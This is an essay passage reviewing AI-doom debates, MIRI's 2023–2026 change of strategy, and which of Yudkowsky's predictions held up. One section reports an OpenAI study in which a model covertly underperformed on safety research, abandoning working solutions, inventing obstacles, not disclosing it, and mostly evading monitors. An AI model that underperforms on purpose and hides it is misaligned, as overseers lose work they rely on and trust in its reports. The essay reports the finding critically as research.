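The commenters mostly objected to the card game analogy. Joe_Collman pointed out that people facing AGI, unlike *Magic* players, don't know their outs, the ways they could still win. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the ones they can think of will believe they are playing to their outs, while perhaps ruining others they never noticed. He gave the example of buying time, where many bad plans for delaying AGI look rational to a person who assumes that no other way out exists. People can assume this unconsciously, just by failing to ask whether someone else might have an approach they have missed.

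Another commenter said that outs are hard to identify even in games only slightly more complex than *Magic*. If one out is that the next few turns will go less badly than the player expects, then almost any plan aimed at a particular card does worse than ordinary good play. That kind of out is very close to a positive model violation. The player's model includes every card in the deck, and the player can work out the odds of drawing each one. A person who hopes that the model itself is wrong has no particular card to wait for. A third commenter compared the plans they were most optimistic about to tidying up a program without knowing where the bugs are.

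Commenters also worried about what would happen if many people followed the slogan. One expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would start many unrelated projects that worked against each other. Another noted that in a game the worst win beats the best loss, so a player should take the best out available, whatever the sacrifice. Outside games, the size of the sacrifice matters. A drastic action that improves humanity's chances by 2 percentage points might be worth a great deal of pain, but the same action might not be worth it for 0.02 points, even if there is no better option.

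Ladish conceded much of this. He said he knew of no outs and was working on things he thought outs might require, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommended. But he still expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people had found outs and played to them. He also thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger part of the problem than people coming up with dangerous ones. He said Yudkowsky was very good at finding flaws in plans, but that this did not encourage people to propose new ones.

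Joe_Collman largely agreed, but replied that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so the slogan could do net harm even if it misled only a few people. Ladish answered that people inclined to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people. Ladish's point about the shortage of plans seems stronger, because a plan has to exist before criticism can improve it.

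### One surprise or any of twenty

The earlier illustration of twenty possible discoveries counted only whether a preparation would be relevant. But a general preparation will usually be worse at exploiting any given surprise than a plan made for it, so a group deciding how general its preparations should be has to weigh this too.

Suppose one of the twenty discoveries has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a plan made for it works half the time if it does. That plan has a 0.5 percent chance of success. There is a 20 percent chance that one of the twenty will happen, so a general plan matches the specific one if it works in just 2.5 percent of those cases. The general plan can be twenty times worse at using a surprise and still be as good a choice.

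Now let one surprise have a 10 percent chance by itself, and keep the total at 20 percent. The plan made for that surprise yields 5 percent, and the general plan must work in 25 percent of cases to match it. In both examples the break-even point is

*g* = *s* × (*p* / *P*)

where *g* is the general plan's chance of working if any surprise comes, *s* is the specific plan's chance if its own surprise comes, *p* is the chance of that surprise, and *P* is the chance of any surprise at all. The choice depends on how far the probability is concentrated in surprises that one can name. Joe_Collman's warning that known outs may be a small share of all outs is a warning about *p* / *P*, and this fraction is hard to estimate, because *P* includes surprises that nobody has thought of.

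With the same twenty equal surprises, we can calculate how much a specific plan loses by spoiling other people's chances. If others are already pursuing a general plan that works in 2.5 percent of cases, adding the specific plan raises the overall chance of success from 0.5 percent to 0.975 percent. If the specific plan also halves everyone's ability to use the other nineteen surprises, half of that gain is lost. If it ruins the other nineteen completely, the whole gain is lost and the chance returns to 0.5 percent.

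### What Bensinger would prepare

Bensinger replied with a list when a reader asked what other alignment researchers should do if MIRI expected their work to fail. The reader said the message was presumably not to give up or work for MIRI.

He wanted people in the field to think more clearly, which included maintaining norms of honest and fairly open communication. He wanted machine-learning researchers and academic scientists to understand the situation better, and he wanted people to resolve their major disagreements and get better at resolving future ones. He also wanted more attempts at alignment itself, especially by new approaches. He thought the biggest obstacle was that current methods produce AI systems whose workings are very hard to understand, and that researchers should therefore look for ways to understand them or for methods that yield more transparent systems.

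Bensinger's remaining items deal with miracles directly. He said people should think through the plausible ones and build skilled teams in advance. For example, they could turn a group like Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, into one of the best in the world at running machine-learning experiments, so that it would be ready if somebody found a way to make major progress. Yudkowsky had wanted closed projects to provide a similar capacity. Bensinger also included indirect help, such as recruiting physicists who might see the problem differently.

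Much of this would be useful whatever the surprise turned out to be, but Bensinger thought alignment was still the most likely source of crucial positive surprises, if any came. He added that Yudkowsky might disagree. Bensinger's position is a middle course between naming one surprise and preparing for all of them, since a person may have a view about which field a helpful discovery will come from without being able to describe the discovery.

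### Outs and miracles in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 there were enough replies for Ruby, a LessWrong writer, to review them in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*. Ruby found that the dignity framing basically worked, but had tentative doubts about playing to outs. It might lead more easily to fantasy plans, or push people to design complete strategies, such as one that needs a 10 percent event and then an independent 30 percent event, and so succeeds 3 percent of the time. Ruby thought robust strategies of that kind were too hard to make, and preferred partial improvements, such as better tools for understanding AI systems or at least having talked to governments. Ladish's argument for working on a single necessary step would permit most of these, so the disagreement is smaller than the slogans make it seem.

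Ruby also doubted that many people can believe the odds are very low and still find the original goal motivating. Those who seem to manage it may have quietly adopted the goal of playing to their outs as well as possible, which Ruby considered the same as pursuing dignity. Another critic of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that looking for dignified plans is different from looking for plans that would get one's mother out of a vault. Ruby replied that this is true only of people who are bad at making dignified plans.

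In a companion essay, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby described the aim as "creating space for miracles". Ruby thought the work probably wouldn't help, but might leave people better placed if one of the gloomy assumptions proved wrong. Ruby guessed at a 3 or 5 percent chance that things would go well, and felt tempted to go lower. Ruby's explanation was that many people prefer a certain bad outcome to a less bad but uncertain one, and that bad news hurts less when they have no hope left to lose. If Ruby is right, some pessimists will be surer of their model than the evidence warrants, and slower to notice when it fails.

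A commenter in another LessWrong discussion complained that people used the idea of outs too freely, telling themselves that perhaps they only needed to beat China, or that alignment might be far easier than they had feared. In 2026 someone offered a rule for personal life that guards against the opposite error. People who expect the world to end soon might take their children on a trip they have long imagined, but should not spend so much that they would be sorry to hear of a treaty giving everyone three more decades.

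The fullest recent case for a particular hope is the *FAQ* (August 2026) by the LessWrong writer TsviBT, which defends reprogenetics, or engineering the genes that parents pass on to their children. The aim is to produce many exceptionally intelligent people, who might solve alignment or find some other way to avoid disaster. TsviBT argues that there are few outs, and that amplifying human intelligence is a feasible one but solving alignment quickly is not. An obvious objection is that AGI will arrive while these people are still children. TsviBT grants that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues that the cases where it comes later matter enough to justify the work.

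The calculation takes a constant yearly chance that AGI arrives, and asks what humanity gains if the intervention saves the world in 40 years instead of 50. The gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those dates. At 5 percent a year it is

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5.2%

and at 10 percent a year it is still about 1 percent. TsviBT adds that bringing a long-term out forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause in AI development last a year longer. A pause, on this view, needs something to wait for.

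Another argument for backing a particular hope is that it may be neglected. If people each choose the most important field, they will all choose the same one, and TsviBT asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a hundred people working at cross-purposes, because a field can cover several outs even if each person works on only one.

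TsviBT does not condition on a hope, because the calculation counts no gain from futures in which AGI arrives first. But the result is very sensitive to the yearly chance of AGI arriving. Even at 10 percent a year, there is about a one in five chance that AGI has not arrived after 15 years. For someone who puts the chance of AGI taking more than 15 years at one in 100, and keeps the yearly rate constant, the gain falls below a thousandth of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that the intervention saves the world once complete. If it has only a 20 percent chance of doing so, the 5.2 points become about one. TsviBT calls the piece a collection of arguments in one direction, and it leaves out the ways amplifying intelligence could increase the danger.

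## Which surprises came, and how MIRI changed course, 2023 to 2026

The clearest helpful surprise since 2021 came from politics, where Yudkowsky had expected little. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an invitee asked whether it was hopeless to stir up enough public fear to make every AGI project harder to run. Yudkowsky asked what this would achieve: "3 months of delay at the cost of a tremendous amount of goodwill?" He thought even a two-year delay would achieve nothing if everyone died afterwards. If a technical miracle did arrive, people might be too frightened to allow the project that could use it, or officials might decide that their own country had to build AGI first. An invitee guessed that public hostility to genetically modifying humans had slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the hostility had blocked good uses along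 with bad ones and driven the science into other countries, so it was a poor example of public fear leading to good results.

He was no more hopeful about treaties. Later that month the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, predicted that governments and wider society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as into fighting COVID. Yudkowsky commented that a ban on AI would be far harder to get than the ban on chemical weapons, which people found awful and hardly anyone profited from. He argued that countries would have to shut down existing chip factories, and that America's allies would refuse unless it threatened them, barring a vast shift in popular and elite opinion against AI. He wrote that this shift was "also not going to happen". Carl Shulman, another researcher, pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain through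 the Dutch company ASML. Yudkowsky then conceded that controlling AI chips might take cooperation on the scale of the First World War instead of the Second, though he doubted that the control would last.

### Public opinion and the change of strategy

MIRI said that the public and policymakers were more receptive in 2023 than it had expected. It was also pleasantly surprised by the reception of an interview with Yudkowsky and of his *TIME* article, in which he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum that year by asking attendees for their probability of an AI doomsday. MIRI said that in January it would not have predicted this level of interest.

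MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It therefore put public communication and policy ahead of its technical research. The following month, MIRI said more bluntly that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected political compromise to weaken any lesser law until it was useless. In the meantime, it asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decide to.

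MIRI did not think a halt was likely. It called its policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of. It thought the situation looked only a little less bleak than it had a year earlier. MIRI could choose this plan over the others without assuming it would succeed.

MIRI called the public response a surprise. It seems to qualify as a positive model violation, because Yudkowsky had ruled out a large shift in opinion and a substantial one began within two years. The violation was small, since a treaty needs more than worried voters. ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused the shift by drawing the public's attention to AI, but they also led some people at MIRI to think that a world-destroying AGI might need few further advances in algorithms.

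The preparation Yudkowsky most wanted in 2021, closed machine-learning projects staffed by trustworthy people, did not help MIRI use this surprise. MIRI could use the surprise because it had spent years saying publicly what it believed. This fits Yudkowsky's later argument that people who lie to keep others calm will have no credibility when an opportunity comes.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They also say the situation is "not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it. In 2021 the hope had been that alignment would turn out to be easier than Yudkowsky thought. The hope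 in the book depends on his having been wrong about politics, and it remains even if he was entirely right about alignment.

Yudkowsky had earlier asked what a delay would be for. He and Soares now think humanity should use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. TsviBT makes a similar case for reprogenetics.

MIRI has kept to this course. In May 2026 it wrote that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods, and noted widespread calls for an international ban. *Announcing* (2026), its June newsletter, introduced a channel for AI news and analysis and described a planned debate at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence. By October MIRI was compiling Chinese statements that signalled willingness to engage on AI governance, and giving away a thousand copies of the book "in celebration of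 still being alive and fighting".

Governments have done much less than MIRI wants, and none of the steps below has halted frontier AI. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in "The AI arms race has a new front", wrote that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

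American voters rejected data centres in dozens of local ballots that month. But opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026). Yudkowsky's warning that public feeling can't be steered seems to have held up better than his forecast that there would be little of it.

### GPT-3 and MuZero

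The technical statements from 2021 are harder to score. Yudkowsky told the invitees that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "doesn't scale", and that he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play chess, Go and video games. He and Ngo discussed what he meant in a debate that same month. MuZero looks ahead through possible moves, and its operators can make it play better by letting it search further, while GPT-3 had no such dial. Yudkowsky thought the system that kills everyone would probably be one that becomes more dangerous when somebody turns a dial up. Without that context, his statement about GPT-3 sounds plainly wrong today, because larger language models kept improving.

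The leading systems of 2026 did grow out of language models. Companies added reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success and which DeepMind had used for MuZero. They also gave the systems a dial. In "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)" (November 2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's newest system first when run at its highest setting. So Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about what today's systems would grow out of, but largely right about the dial. He also suspected that adding layers to GPT-3 would not by itself produce "GPT-6 which is a true AGI". OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, but its training included reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test his suspicion.

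Yudkowsky conceded part of this at the time. When he and Ngo discussed whether GPT-3 counted against his views, he called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He thought Amodei's view was close to Paul Christiano's.

It is less clear that this error was helpful. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy argued that it was, because MIRI's old thought experiments featured machines that granted wishes in disastrous ways, while language models turned out to be helpful "genies" that mostly do what people want. One reply is that a superintelligence would always have understood what people meant, and that the difficulty is making it act accordingly when the stakes are high and nobody can check. On that view, the helpfulness of present systems is welcome but is evidence only about the easier part of the problem.

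### What cheap proof can prove

Steve Omohundro, the one questioner in the 2021 chat who gave his name, was more optimistic because of mathematical proof. Computers can check proofs quickly. A 500-line program could check all 38,000 theorems in the Metamath library, and an early AI prover could already prove 56 percent of them. Omohundro expected AI provers to improve quickly. Engineers could then prove limits on what an AI system does, and build hardware that runs AI software only if it comes with a valid proof. He gave the example of a robot butler that provably stays on the premises.

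Proofs about software now take much less work to produce. In "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI system Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. An earlier project took 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

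That result also illustrates Yudkowsky's objection. He asked Omohundro what the safety theorem would be. An AI system is an enormous collection of numbers that nobody can read, and researchers can prove bounds on the rounding errors in its arithmetic without learning anything about what it is trying to do. Even if they could read its goals, they would need a less formal argument that those goals meant in the real world what people wanted them to mean. The success of automated proof therefore does not violate his model. It could still help with containment, because software without exploitable faults is harder for an AI system to break out of, but it gives little protection against a system that can persuade its operators to release it.

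Progress in mathematics doesn't violate the model either. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, before the world ends. His model therefore allowed for results such as OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) described that proof in "The Mathocalypse". Yudkowsky had also said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that research at once, since it looked much easier than anything else. Researchers now have AI provers, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would save the world.

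### AI systems that do alignment research

In the 2021 debates, Ngo hoped that AI systems would make progress on alignment faster than humans can, before any system was able to take over the world. He pointed out that evolution had shaped humans to pursue power over long periods, whereas a company could train a system on scientific tasks lasting a few hours or days. Such a system might be excellent at those tasks but stop acting coherently after a week. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars and hoping that it would be unable to drive blue ones. He also thought that asking an AI for alignment research was more dangerous than asking it for nanosystems, because alignment research would require it to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

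In the same debate, Yudkowsky used the phrase "advance-specified miracles" for helpful surprises that somebody can describe beforehand. The one he discussed was that training might produce an AI that designs nanosystems by combining a vast number of shallow patterns, without learning enough about the wider world to notice the humans in it. He considered this one of the more plausible miracles of its kind, but said that his model did not predict it, and that you aren't entitled to start believing in particular miracles because your model predicts your death.

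Two months later, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah drafted a summary of the debate for his newsletter. He wrote that Yudkowsky considered it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could help save the world by doing better alignment research. When the two went over the draft in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Yudkowsky objected that this proposal was "just not plausible". He argued that an AI that can do such work is dangerous because of the work itself, however narrowly it goes about it. Shah explained that he had taken "plausible" from Yudkowsky's remark about advance-specified miracles, which he had read as covering this proposal. Given Yudkowsky's objection, an AI that did useful alignment research safely would contradict his model more sharply than the miracle he had named.

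AI systems are gaining the ability to do research. In "TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), an AI system chose the experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts. But the systems that can do this are general ones that companies train to work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, not the forgetful specialists Ngo described.

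People also can't simply trust AI systems with safety work. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI gave its system GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The system completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10 percent when it was described as safety research, and it didn't disclose the worse work. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this. An earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

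OpenAI linked the drop to the system's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching AI models to evade monitoring. It thought an open refusal would often have been reasonable. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. This behavior is much less serious than the deadly deception Yudkowsky feared, but it counts against Ngo's hope, because people who rely on an AI system for alignment research need to know when it isn't trying. In 2021, an invitee had expected signs of trouble to appear early, and here they did, but it was people who noticed them.

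Another experiment bears on the older dispute about 2 + 2 = 5, in which an invitee told Yudkowsky that it depends how deep the training goes. "Teaching Claude Why" (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared several ways of training older versions of Claude. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits, as Yudkowsky expected of a patch. Training a system to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting the system's own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task.

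The invitee seems to have been right that depth matters, at least for systems of this strength. The result is a modest helpful surprise for anyone who expected all such training to stay shallow. But the tests did not involve a system smarter than its supervisors, which is where Yudkowsky saw the danger. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey also wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

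Companies have also behaved slightly better than "Death with Dignity" predicted. Yudkowsky had imagined managers who are warned about a deceptive system and go ahead anyway. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) described OpenAI holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. But OpenAI released a successor in November, so the delay was short, whereas Yudkowsky's managers would have had to stop until the problem was solved.

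### Whether anything could refute the model

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can fit it to whatever AI systems do before the predicted catastrophe. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. A commenter on the strategy MIRI published in 2024 had made much the same complaint, arguing that a model strong enough to support sweeping claims about extinction should also yield new predictions about the years beforehand, and that MIRI had rarely offered any.

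This is a serious problem for anyone waiting for a positive model violation. Take again a person who is 90 percent sure of a model in which success has a 1 percent chance, and who gives success a 30 percent chance if the model is wrong. Suppose that the model gives some event a 10 percent chance, and that the event has a 60 percent chance if the model is wrong. If it happens, confidence in the model should fall to

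(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 60%

and the overall chance of success rises from 3.9 percent to 12.6 percent. (The figures are invented.) But if the person never wrote down the 10 percent, and decides afterwards that the model allowed for the event just as well, confidence stays at 90 percent. The surprise has come and the person has not noticed.

Yudkowsky's usual answer is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. One commenter compared this to climate science, where scientists can predict something about the year 2100 but not the weather in two months. Another accepted the comparison but used it against Yudkowsky, since a climate model for 2100 also predicts the climate of 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky before then. A third offered a better example for Yudkowsky's side.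 Leonardo da Vinci inferred from birds that flying machines were possible, and he was right even though he was wrong about how they would work.

The flight example shows that a person can know an endpoint without knowing the path. But Leonardo knew that flight was possible, whereas the disputed claim is that something will almost certainly happen. He could not have learned from watching birds that the first aeroplane would crash.

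A stronger reply is that Yudkowsky made testable predictions, and some of them have failed. He said that opinion would not turn, and it began to. He expected AGI to resemble MuZero more than GPT-3, and was at best half right. He also allowed for AI systems that prove famous conjectures, and they now do. So evidence can count against at least some parts of the model. But its defenders can call any part inessential after it fails, and only a list made in advance would show which parts the conclusion depends on.

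Yudkowsky told Ngo that he mostly expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and systems that would destroy the world if somebody turned them up. This forecast is hard to use because he did not say what would mark the start of that period. Five years would end in 2028 if counted from GPT-4 in March 2023, or in 2031 if counted from the agents of 2026.

The claim about training would be easier to test. If ability generalises better than trained good behaviour, the gap OpenAI found between safety work and other work should tend to reappear and widen as systems grow stronger, even after companies train against it. If several generations of more capable systems showed no such gap on tests their developers had not trained for, that would be strong evidence against the model. Someone who holds the model could say now how many such generations would persuade them it was wrong.
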